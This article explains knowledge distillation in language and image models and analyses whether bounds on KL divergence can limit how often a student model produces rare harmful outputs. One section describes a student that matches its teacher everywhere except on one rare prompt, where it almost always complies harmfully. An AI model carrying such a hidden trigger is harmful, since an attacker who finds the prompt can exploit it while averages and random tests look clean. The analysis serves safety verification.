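# Knowledge distillation, and whether imitation can bound how far a student model departs from its teacher

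## How a student model is trained to imitate a teacher

In knowledge distillation, one machine-learning model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a model that is cheaper to run. The teacher may be a very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, and the student may be a single smaller network. The idea dates from the 2000s and is now routine in building language models.

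Distillation may also have a safety benefit, because a student that learns only by copying a teacher whose behaviour people already know and accept might be unable to stray far from that behaviour. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what the student copies and how its mistakes are scored in training.

### What a model outputs

A network that classifies images ends in a list of raw scores, one for each class. These scores are logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities qᵢ that add up to one:

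qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model does the same thing with tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) instead of classes. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one of them using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A complete output produced this way is called a rollout.

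Ordinary training compares the model's probabilities with a known right answer, such as a person's label for a photo or the token that came next in a document. The penalty, or loss, is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Distillation replaces the right answer with the teacher's output, or uses both.

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained smaller, faster models to imitate large ensembles of models, usually with little loss in performance. They had search engines, handheld computers and hearing aids in mind. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and changed what the student copies.

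### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a photo of a BMW, labelled only "BMW". A trained teacher also assigns small probabilities to the wrong answers, with a far higher probability for "garbage truck" than for "carrot". They argued that the ratios between these small probabilities hold much of what the teacher has learned about how to generalise. They called the full set of probabilities soft targets, in contrast to the hard target of a single label.

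The trouble is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the informative ratios lie between numbers close to zero. Their remedy was to divide every logit by a temperature τ before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Suppose the teacher's logits for the photo are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot (the figures are made up, but the pattern is typical).

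| Target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at τ = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
| Teacher at τ = 4 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |

The hard label marks a truck and a carrot as equally wrong. At τ = 1 the teacher's probability for the truck is about 400 times its probability for the carrot, but this difference has little effect on the student's training. Raising the temperature makes the effect large enough to learn from, because the correction is driven by the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. For a student that has learned only the label, with logits of 10, 1 and 1, the gap for the truck is 0.002 at τ = 1 and 0.088 at τ = 4.

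The full loss has two parts:

L = α · CE(label, student at τ = 1) + (1 − α) · τ² · CE(teacher at τ, student at τ)

CE is cross-entropy, which for soft targets is −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. The weight α sets how much the true label counts. The factor τ² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets (the signals that adjust the student), which shrink roughly as 1/τ². Without it, changing the temperature would also shift the balance between the soft-target and true-label terms. After training, the student runs at τ = 1.

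Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the loss gave much less weight to matching the label than to matching the teacher. They kept the label term because a small student typically cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. The standard loss therefore pulls the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

When the temperature τ is very high, the gradient for each student logit zᵢ is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(Nτ²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit, N is the number of classes and both sets of logits average zero. Training then approximately minimises the squared difference between the two models' logits, which is how Caruana's group had trained its compressed models. Lower temperatures put little weight on matching the logits of classes that the teacher rates as very unlikely. This can be an advantage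 for a very small student. A network with only 30 units per layer, for example, did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels in the usual way made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, but only 14 after a single adjustment to its bias against that class. The size of the adjustment was chosen using the test set itself, so the second figure is somewhat optimistic. Even so, the student had learned to recognise 3s without seeing any in training, using only the probabilities the teacher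 gave to "3" for images of other digits.

Soft targets also reduce the amount of training data a student needs. *Dark knowledge*, the slides for a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on the same work, describes a speech model that classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. A new model trained on only 3% of the data reached 57.0% with soft targets. Without them, it peaked at 44.5% and then got worse.

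### Forward and reverse KL

With language models the teacher supplies a distribution at every position in a text. *Gemma 2* (2024), a Google report, gives the loss for one position as −Σₓ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c), where c is the preceding text, x runs over the possible next tokens, and T and S stand for teacher and student. This is again a cross-entropy. It differs only by a constant from a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

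KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so we can compare a student with a teacher in two ways. Forward KL, or KL(teacher ‖ student), is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, averaged over outputs sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL, or KL(student ‖ teacher), is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, averaged over outputs sampled from the student.

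Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the next word can be only one of three. The table compares two imperfect students, using natural logarithms.

| Model | Monday | Tuesday | fire | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Loose student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

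For the narrow student, forward KL is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.91 + 0 = 1.57. The only positive term comes from "Tuesday", which has probability 0.49 under the teacher but 0.01 under the student. For the loose student, reverse KL is 0.35 ln(0.35/0.50) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.49) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.01) = −0.12 − 0.12 + 1.02 = 0.78. The only positive term comes from "fire", which has probability 0.30 under the student but 0.01 under the teacher.

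The two measures rank the students differently. The student that announces a fire three times in ten is clearly the better copy under forward KL, which ordinary distillation minimizes.

### Probabilities, text, or the model itself

Training a student to match its teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities. A large vocabulary has many of them, so some developers keep only part of the distribution. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes storing a sparse version with k entries per token. NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), kept the teacher's top 128 tokens for the smaller of its two students and combined the remaining probability into one extra entry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes saving the output of the teachers' last internal layer and rebuilding the full set of logits from it when needed, which requires the teachers' weights (the learned numbers that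 make up the network).

The teacher and student also need a common vocabulary so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens. *TokAlign* (2025) tested the benefit of this by replacing the vocabulary of a small model, Pythia, with its teacher's. With Qwen2 7B as the teacher, matching token probabilities then outperformed training on the teacher's written answers by up to 4.4%.

Training on written answers is the cheaper method and requires only text. The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's responses and trains the student to predict them token by token, as if people had written them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example prompts and responses. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on the model-sharing platform, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning compact Qwen and Llama models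 on reasoning written by its large R1 model. Anyone who can query a model can train a student on its responses, even without the owner's permission.

Training on text sampled from the teacher has, on average, the same objective as training on the teacher's probabilities, though the signal is noisier. Each sampled token is a random draw from the teacher's soft targets, so over enough samples the SFT loss averages out to the same cross-entropy, and minimising it minimises forward KL. But this holds only if the developer keeps every sample unchanged, and developers rarely do. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the larger of the pair, NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, so a student trained on the rest imitates a filtered version of the teacher whose reasoning responses are all at least 5,000 tokens long.

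In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer 2.5 model this way, according to Hugging Face. Its engineers add a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input, and the model with the hint serves as teacher for the same model without it. A KL term pulls the student towards the teacher until the student shows the behaviour without the hint. An earlier saved copy of the model can also be the teacher, to restore skills that later training has erased. In both cases the developer needs the model's weights, because training changes them.

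### How developers use distillation in 2026

Compression is still the most familiar use of distillation. NVIDIA's two Nemotron 3.5 models, Super and Lightning, each trained for a trillion tokens against the next-larger model in the family. Super has 120 billion parameters and learned from the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, while Lightning has 30 billion and learned from the previous Super. Lightning's loss resembles the one in the 2015 paper. It gives a weight of 0.9 to forward KL and 0.1 to predicting the true next token, which NVIDIA included to give the student some signal on rare tokens. Super used a variant of reverse KL instead. Both students began as trained models, and for Lightning NVIDIA raised the learning rate slowly to limit how far the student drifted from its starting point early on.

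Google distils its smaller Gemini 2.5 models, those of "Flash size and below". The evidence that Gemma 4 is distilled is indirect. Its technical report describes the training as similar to Gemma 3's, which relied on a large teacher, and Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4 involves some distillation.

The use of distillation that spread fastest in 2026 is merging models. Developers improve language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test, but skills gained in one round tend to fade in the next. Many developers now train a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or tool use, and then distil the specialists into one model. The student generates its own rollouts, and the relevant specialist scores each token. DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this procedure, using more than ten teachers. Its loss is a weighted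 sum of reverse KL terms, Σᵢ wᵢ KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ).

These teachers are usually no bigger than the student. Nemotron 3.5 Super's student and specialist teachers branched off from the same checkpoint, so the student starts out close to its teachers. But teachers can also be larger than the student. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, describes using five specialists with 4 billion parameters each to train one student with 0.8 billion. This combines the specialists' abilities and compresses them into a smaller model in the same step.

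Developers differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use to train the student. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because estimates from single tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports merging seven specialists using only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student generated, although the developers' software could compare the whole vocabulary. They also switched off all rewards for correct answers at this stage, so the student learned only from its teachers. MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, can combine the teachers' scores with rewards for good outcomes, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes.

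Teachers also generate training data, often for another company's student. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was the main source of reasoning examples for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced long translations for it, and chat examples came from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. The choice of teacher matters in ways that are hard to predict. When DeepSeek V4 Pro generated most of the reasoning data for the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra, the student's reasoning scores largely levelled off after one pass through the data. With Kimi K3's data, Super kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA guesses that Kimi's reasoning is denser, so a smaller student needs more passes over it.

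It is hard to say which model is Nemotron 3.5 Super's teacher. Super was trained to match Ultra's probabilities, learned from text generated by several other companies' models, went through reinforcement learning with no teacher, and then learned to imitate specialist models derived from itself. It scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 49.7% for the post-trained Ultra. Because its training had so many stages, the result is weak evidence of what imitation alone would have produced.

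## What it means for a student to stay close to its teacher

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are correct. Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not they are correct. Nemotron 3.5 Super scored higher than its teacher, Ultra, on SWE-bench Pro, so it must have solved some problems that Ultra did not. Those solutions improved its accuracy, but they also reduced its fidelity because they differed from Ultra's outputs.

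Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that a student's accuracy is easy to mistake for closeness to its teacher, because accurate models tend to agree with one another. Suppose three independently trained classifiers label 55%, 75% and 95% of test images correctly. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of the images, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, even though neither weaker model is a copy of the strongest. To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues train a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If both students match the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general competence rather than copying.

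Shared mistakes are another sign of copying. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study in particle physics, compares distilled students with the same networks trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled network repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the network trained without one.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the teacher and the student receive the same prompt. Write T(y) and S(y) for the probabilities they give to an output y. An event E is any set of outputs, such as all those that contain working malware, and T(E) and S(E) are the total probabilities of that set. There are four common ways to compare the models:

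- Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models have the same most likely output.
- Average KL is the forward or reverse KL on each input, averaged over the inputs.
- Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between S(E) and T(E) for any event E. It equals half the sum of |S(y) − T(y)| over all outputs.
- The worst-case ratio is the largest value of S(y)/T(y) for any output y.

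The choice strongly affected how the two imperfect students completed "The meeting is on". The narrow student nearly always produced "Monday", while the loose one produced "fire" three times in ten.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Worst-case ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.96 |
| Loose | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 30 |

The loose student is closer to the teacher in total variation, as it is in forward KL, but the narrow student is much closer by the worst-case ratio. The narrow student produces every word less than twice as often as the teacher does, while the loose student produces "fire" 30 times as often.

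Top-1 agreement is the weakest of the four as a limit on behaviour. If a teacher almost always refuses a harmful request and its student refuses it 51% of the time, both have the same most likely response, so their agreement is perfect. But a user who samples from the student gets the harmful response the other 49% of the time.

The student's probability of any event E is at most the teacher's plus the total variation distance between them, or S(E) ≤ T(E) + TV. This bound works well for common behaviour. If the teacher adds a warning to half its answers and TV is 0.01, the student adds one to between 49% and 51% of its own. The bound is much looser for rare events. If the teacher's probability of an event is one in a million, the same TV allows the student's to be about 10,000 times higher.

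The worst-case ratio r limits how much more likely any event can be under the student than under the teacher. If S(y) ≤ r·T(y) for every output y, then summing over the outputs in an event E gives S(E) ≤ r·T(E). *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this fact to limit copying, with a "safe" model trained without the copyrighted work in place of the teacher. The limit is loose for common behaviour, because if the teacher leaves out a warning half the time, a student with a ratio of 2 could always leave it out.

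KL divergence, in either direction, also depends on the ratios between the student's and teacher's probabilities, but only through an average of their logarithms. That average can be small even when a few outputs have huge ratios.

### From a KL figure to a limit on an event

Distillation minimises KL, so developers usually have a KL figure to hand, and it would be useful to convert it into a limit on what the student does. The first step is to replace each output with a yes-or-no label, such as "harmful" or "not harmful". The KL between the labels cannot exceed the KL between the outputs, because labelling discards detail that might have told the two models apart. This is the data processing inequality. If t and s are the teacher's and student's probabilities of "yes", it gives

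t ln(t/s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) ≤ KL(T ‖ S)

Pinsker's inequality follows from this:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof that 2·TV² ≤ KL. The left-hand side of the yes-or-no formula equals the integral of (t − x)/(x(1 − x)) from s to t. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, this is at least the integral of 4(t − x), which equals 2(t − s)². The bound holds for every event, including the one with the largest gap, where (t − s)² equals TV². Total variation is the same in both directions, so the inequality holds for both forward and reverse KL.

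Total variation never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's inequality is empty once KL passes 2 nats (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit there:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality holds because two distributions with a finite KL must overlap. For each output, take the smaller of T(y) and S(y). These smaller values add up to 1 − TV, and the larger values add up to 1 + TV. Let B be the sum of √(T(y)·S(y)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, B² is at most (1 − TV)(1 + TV), or 1 − TV². But B is also the teacher's average of √(S(y)/T(y)), and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so B² is at least e^(−KL). Together, these bounds give e^(−KL) ≤ 1 − TV². According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter for a KL of up to 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter beyond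 that.

### A harmful output once in a million

Suppose the teacher does something harmful once in a million outputs, so t = 0.000001, and the KL between the models is 0.01 nats. Under Pinsker's inequality, the student could do it up to about 7% of the time, and under Bretagnolle–Huber, up to about 10%. Both bounds are loose for rare events, so it is better to solve the KL formula for a yes-or-no outcome directly.

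With forward KL, the term t ln(t/s) is only about −0.00001, because the teacher's outputs almost never include the harmful one. What remains is

−ln(1 − s) ≈ 0.01, so s ≈ 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.01

The student can produce harmful outputs about 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the teacher. Almost all of the penalty for this comes from making each harmless output about 1% less likely.

For reverse KL, we exchange the two models:

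s ln(s/t) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − t)) = 0.01

The second term is close to −s, so s·(ln(s/t) − 1) ≈ 0.01. Trying s = 0.00157 gives 0.00157 × (7.36 − 1) ≈ 0.01, so the student can do the harmful thing about 0.16% of the time. Reverse KL is stricter because it counts the student's harmful outputs, but the penalty for each one is the logarithm of the student's probability over the teacher's, which grows slowly. The penalty is only 7.4 nats for a harmful output that the student produces 1,570 times as often as the teacher.

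With a worst-case ratio of 2, the calculation is s ≤ 2 × 0.000001, or two in a million.

These limits are exact, so a better proof could not lower the 1%. A student reaches the KL limits if it multiplies the probability of every harmful output by the same large factor and the probability of every other output by a factor just below one.

Between KL and the worst-case ratio lies a family called the Rényi divergences, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, describe in detail. Each has an order, α:

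D_α(S ‖ T) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ S(y)^α · T(y)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes reverse KL, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the worst-case ratio. Higher orders give more weight to outputs with large ratios. At order 2, a divergence of at most 0.01 requires s²/t + (1 − s)²/(1 − t) ≤ e^0.01, which limits s to about 0.0001.

| Limit on the student | Most harmful outputs per million |
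| --- | --- |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 10,001 |
| Forward KL of 0.01 | 9,960 |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 | 1,570 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 of 0.01 | 101 |
| Worst-case ratio of 2 | 2 |

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain the pattern in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*. Bounding a rare event requires control over all the moments of the log-ratio (its average, its spread and so on), and KL controls only the average. A student with a much larger KL can therefore be the safer one. A student with a worst-case ratio of 2 can have a reverse KL of up to 0.69 nats, 69 times the figure in the example.

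A refined form of Pinsker's inequality in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) implies that the maximum probability the student can give a rare event shrinks roughly in proportion to forward KL, rather than to its square root as in the ordinary form. Lowering forward KL therefore helps more than the ordinary form suggests, but holding the student to two harmful outputs in a million would require a forward KL of about 0.0000003 nats, more than 30,000 times lower than in the example.

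Forward KL can also be far too strict. Suppose the student is trained on a sample of the teacher's outputs that happens to contain no harmful ones, and it learns never to produce harmful outputs. Few people would object to that deviation, but forward KL is infinite because the student gives zero probability to outputs the teacher occasionally produces.

### Adding up the divergence over a long output

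So far KL has described complete outputs. Language-model developers often report it per token, and the chain rule connects the two. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for an output of H tokens

KL(T ‖ S) = Σₕ E[ KL between the next-token distributions at step h ]

The sum runs from h = 1 to H, and E is an average over the preceding text, which must be written by the teacher for forward KL and by the student for reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) prove both versions in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* and note that switching the writer, such as by using forward KL on text written by the student, does not in general give either divergence between complete outputs.

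At 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence over 1,000 tokens totals 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance (TV) by 2.24, which is no limit because TV never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds it by 0.99998. If the teacher's chance of a harmful output is one in a million, a forward KL of 10 nats allows the student to produce one 99.995% of the time, and a reverse KL of 10 nats allows about 76%. Van Erven and Harremoës show that if the student makes an event E certain but keeps the relative probabilities of the outputs within it unchanged, the reverse KL is −ln T(E) nats, where T(E) is the teacher's probability of E. For the harmful output, that is 13.8 nats, the total for 1,382 tokens at the same rate.

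The total permits these figures, but an actual student may do much better. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the total KL grew in proportion to output length. They also measured how often the source of the training data produced an output that the trained model made at least N times less likely, and this share did not grow with length. So a student with a total of 10 nats may be a good copy, but the total cannot show that it is. Their measure concerns outputs that the student produces too rarely, whereas a safety claim usually concerns outputs that it produces too often.

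Worst-case ratios also multiply across tokens. If the student's probability for each token can be up to 1.01 times the teacher's, its probability for a 1,000-token output can be up to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times the teacher's. An output with a one-in-a-million chance under the teacher could then have a 2% chance under the student. Keeping the whole output within a factor of 2 would require a ratio of about 1.0007 at each token. A useful limit therefore has to apply to complete outputs.

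### A student that differs on one rare input

Averaging over inputs can hide as much as averaging over outputs. A student could be identical to its teacher except on one prompt, which appears once in a million prompts. Suppose both models can only refuse or comply, and complying is harmful. The teacher complies once in a million times on every prompt, but the student complies 99% of the time on the rare one.

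| Measure | On the rare prompt | Averaged over all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 agreement | 0% | 99.9999% |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.000001 |
| Forward KL | 4.6 nats | 0.000005 nats |
| Reverse KL | 13.6 nats | 0.00001 nats |

Every average looks excellent. The worst-case ratio on the rare prompt is 990,000.

Whether this matters depends on who chooses the prompts. If they arrive at random, the averages describe the risk fairly, and the student's overall rate of harm is about two in a million instead of one. But someone who discovers the prompt can send it as often as they like, and the student will comply 99% of the time. A claim that covers deliberate misuse therefore has to hold for every prompt an attacker could send, not just on average over ordinary prompts.

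The student's training is unlikely to correct the fault. A set of 100,000 prompts drawn at random would miss the rare prompt about nine times in ten, and the training loss would then be the same with or without the fault. Testing with random prompts has the same weakness. Stanton and colleagues call the general problem identifiability, meaning that the distillation data may not be enough to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. They expect a student that matches its teacher on a comprehensive dataset to match it on test data, but a dataset that omits the rare prompt is not comprehensive enough to reveal this fault.

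The rare input can also be a partly written output. Piskorz and colleagues construct a student that matches its teacher except after one particular piece of text, where the student chooses evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a tiny probability. If that probability is one in a million, the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is 500,000. But if the student reaches this point in one output in a thousand, the difference adds only 0.006 nats to the reverse KL.

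In use, a student trained on its teacher's outputs continues text that it wrote itself, so it may reach points where it has had little practice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) distinguishes between a learner's error in situations the expert reaches and its performance in situations the learner reaches, where one mistake can lead to others. A small forward KL over complete outputs limits both, because it limits total variation, which is the same in either direction. A forward KL of 10 nats provides almost no such limit.

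### What a claim of bounded deviation needs

For rare harm, the claim has to limit a ratio, on each prompt and for complete outputs:

S(E | x) ≤ r · T(E | x)

Here x is any prompt in a stated range, E is any harmful event in a stated list, and r is a modest number such as 2. A low average KL in either direction does not establish this.

Applying the limit to every output would usually be too strict. Birrell and colleagues call a fixed cap on the ratio untenable in many of the statistical problems they study. A student that prefers "cannot" to "can't" may produce some harmless sentences thousands of times as often as its teacher, and nobody needs to prevent that. Applying the limit only to harmful events avoids this problem, but someone then has to define in advance what counts as harmful.

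Another way to relax the limit is to add a small allowance δ, so that S(E | x) ≤ r · T(E | x) + δ. Vyas and colleagues derive a limit of this form from reverse KL by also assuming that the log-ratio stays close to its average except with probability δ. This doesn't help in the one-in-a-million example, because the harmful outputs are exactly those with log-ratios far from the average. δ therefore has to be at least 0.16%, the same figure that reverse KL gave. An allowance is useful only if it is about as small as the acceptable rate of harm.

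Even a strict ratio limits a student only relative to its teacher. If the teacher complies with a harmful request half the time, a student with a worst-case ratio of 2 may comply every time. Vyas and colleagues discuss a similar case in copyright, where a prompt contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Their safe model, which never saw the text in training, would print it, so the other model can print it every time and stay within the limit. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy their definition and still enable verbatim copying.

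## How closely students match their teachers in practice

Imitation can rule out rare harmful outputs only if the student matches its teacher very closely on every prompt, and most students fall far short of this. On standard tests, a student's most likely answer often differs from its teacher's on at least a tenth of inputs, even when the two networks have the same architecture.

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues trained students only on soft targets, without the true labels, to get the closest copies they could. This worked in their easiest case, where the teacher and student were both LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The teacher was trained on only 200 MNIST images and reached about 85% accuracy. The student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on 60,000 MNIST images and up to 700,000 more from a related collection. With enough images, the two gave the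 same answer on over 99% of the test set, so the student also copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

The result was different on CIFAR-100, a harder collection of small photos in 100 classes. When one ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers, learned from another, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test photos, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best student agreed with it on 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, so a large part of the 86% is the ordinary agreement between accurate models.

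The pattern also held for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and for IMDB film reviews, which the models sorted into positive and negative.

| Test | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

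Larger teacher ensembles were easier to copy, even though the student was still a single network. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes, which makes those probabilities easier to match.

### Capacity, data or optimisation

Student capacity was not the main obstacle to matching the teacher in these experiments. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can reproduce it by having the same weights, yet students of this kind also fell short. With ensemble teachers, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

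The student may instead have seen too little data to determine the teacher's behaviour, which is the identifiability problem. Stanton and colleagues tested this by giving students of the five-network ensemble more varied images, including rotated, recoloured and synthetic ones. MixUp, which blends pairs of photos, gave 86% at a temperature of 4. Ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% at the same temperature, so the extra variety added only 1.5 points. Images of random noise made the student worse.

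The researchers also tested whether students were learning from the wrong images. A student usually trains on the same photos as its teacher, and on those photos the teacher is almost always right and very confident. The researchers split the training photos in half, trained the teacher on one half, and compared students trained on either half. The student trained on photos new to the teacher matched the teacher more closely but was less accurate, and agreement with the teacher still reached only about 85%.

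The remaining explanation was optimisation, the process that adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. If it works, the student should at least match the teacher on the images used for distillation. ResNet-56 students trained with crops and flips did so almost perfectly. Adding 50,000 synthetic images lowered agreement on the training data to 95%, and combining rotation, vertical flips and colour changes lowered it to 60% in self-distillation. Yet students trained with this last mixture agreed with their teachers on test photos more than some students that had matched the training data better. A student trained on few kinds of image can therefore match its teacher in training and still differ elsewhere. More varied images show more of the teacher's behaviour but make it harder to match.

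The researchers also used a smaller network, ResNet-20, as both teacher and student. After 300 passes through the training data, their predictions matched on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, ten times as many as a long training run normally uses, they matched on 83.3%. Students trained with Adam, another common optimiser, matched their teacher less often.

A perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights, so they tried starting the student part of the way there:

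θ_start = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

Here θ is a full set of weights. At λ = 0 the student starts from random weights, and at λ = 1 it starts as the teacher. Up to λ = 0.25, training settled on a poor solution. At λ = 0.375, the loss fell to its optimum and agreement on the training data rose to nearly 100%. The student therefore had the capacity to copy its teacher, but the optimiser couldn't find the copy when training started too far from the teacher's weights.

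This head start used the teacher's final weights. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights, rather than its own, made no measurable difference to its outputs. Test agreement was 77.1% with the teacher's initial weights and 77.2% with the student's own, and forward KL was 0.84 nats in both cases. (Shared starting weights matter more because they can let traits pass through apparently unrelated data.) For an average KL of 0.84 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows an average total variation of up to 0.65, so this KL guarantees little about how closely the student matches the teacher, even on typical images.

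Many language-model students start much closer to their teachers, as Nemotron 3.5 Super did to its specialists, and fine-tuning usually changes weights far less than training from scratch does. These students may resemble the ResNet-20 student at λ = 0.375 or above more than the one that started from random weights, but an experiment on small image classifiers can't confirm this.

### Students that outperform their teachers

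A student that copies its teacher perfectly gives the same answers, including the wrong ones, so it has the same accuracy. A student can score higher than its teacher only by answering some inputs differently. If it scores two percentage points higher, the two models must differ on at least 2% of the test inputs.

The single-teacher students in the table beat their teachers. On ImageNet, the student was half a percentage point more accurate, which required a different answer on only 0.5% of photos, but the two models differed on 14.5%. The remaining differences must be corrections offset by new errors, or photos that both models got wrong in different ways. The student corrected the teacher on at most 7.5% of photos and introduced new errors on at most 7%.

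In self-distillation on CIFAR-100, closer copying lowered the student's accuracy. With few distillation images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images, agreement between the two rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

A student can outperform its teacher partly because the standard loss includes a true-label term. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, the labels had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, and all five students of the weakest teacher outperformed it. But Stanton and colleagues trained their students without labels, so there must be another cause. The usual explanation is that softer targets act as regularisation, discouraging a network from fitting the quirks of its training data.

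*Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) formally describes when a student outperforms its teacher. It divides the inputs into those where the student has lower error and those where the teacher does. The student has lower error overall if its advantage on the first group outweighs its disadvantage on the second. The paper's method increases that advantage by giving more weight to training examples on which the student could do better than the teacher.

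Language models show the same effect. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports on a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion. Ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own outputs, left the student below the teacher's average of 73.82% on six tests. A modified method raised the student's average to 76.11%. Developers often want this kind of improvement, but it also means that imitation no longer limits the student to the teacher's level.

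### When closer copying makes a better student

Whether fidelity helps accuracy seems to depend on how much better the teacher is than the student would be on its own. Stanton and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced a single teacher with an ensemble of three networks, which was clearly more accurate than the student. With this teacher, students that matched it more closely were slightly more accurate.

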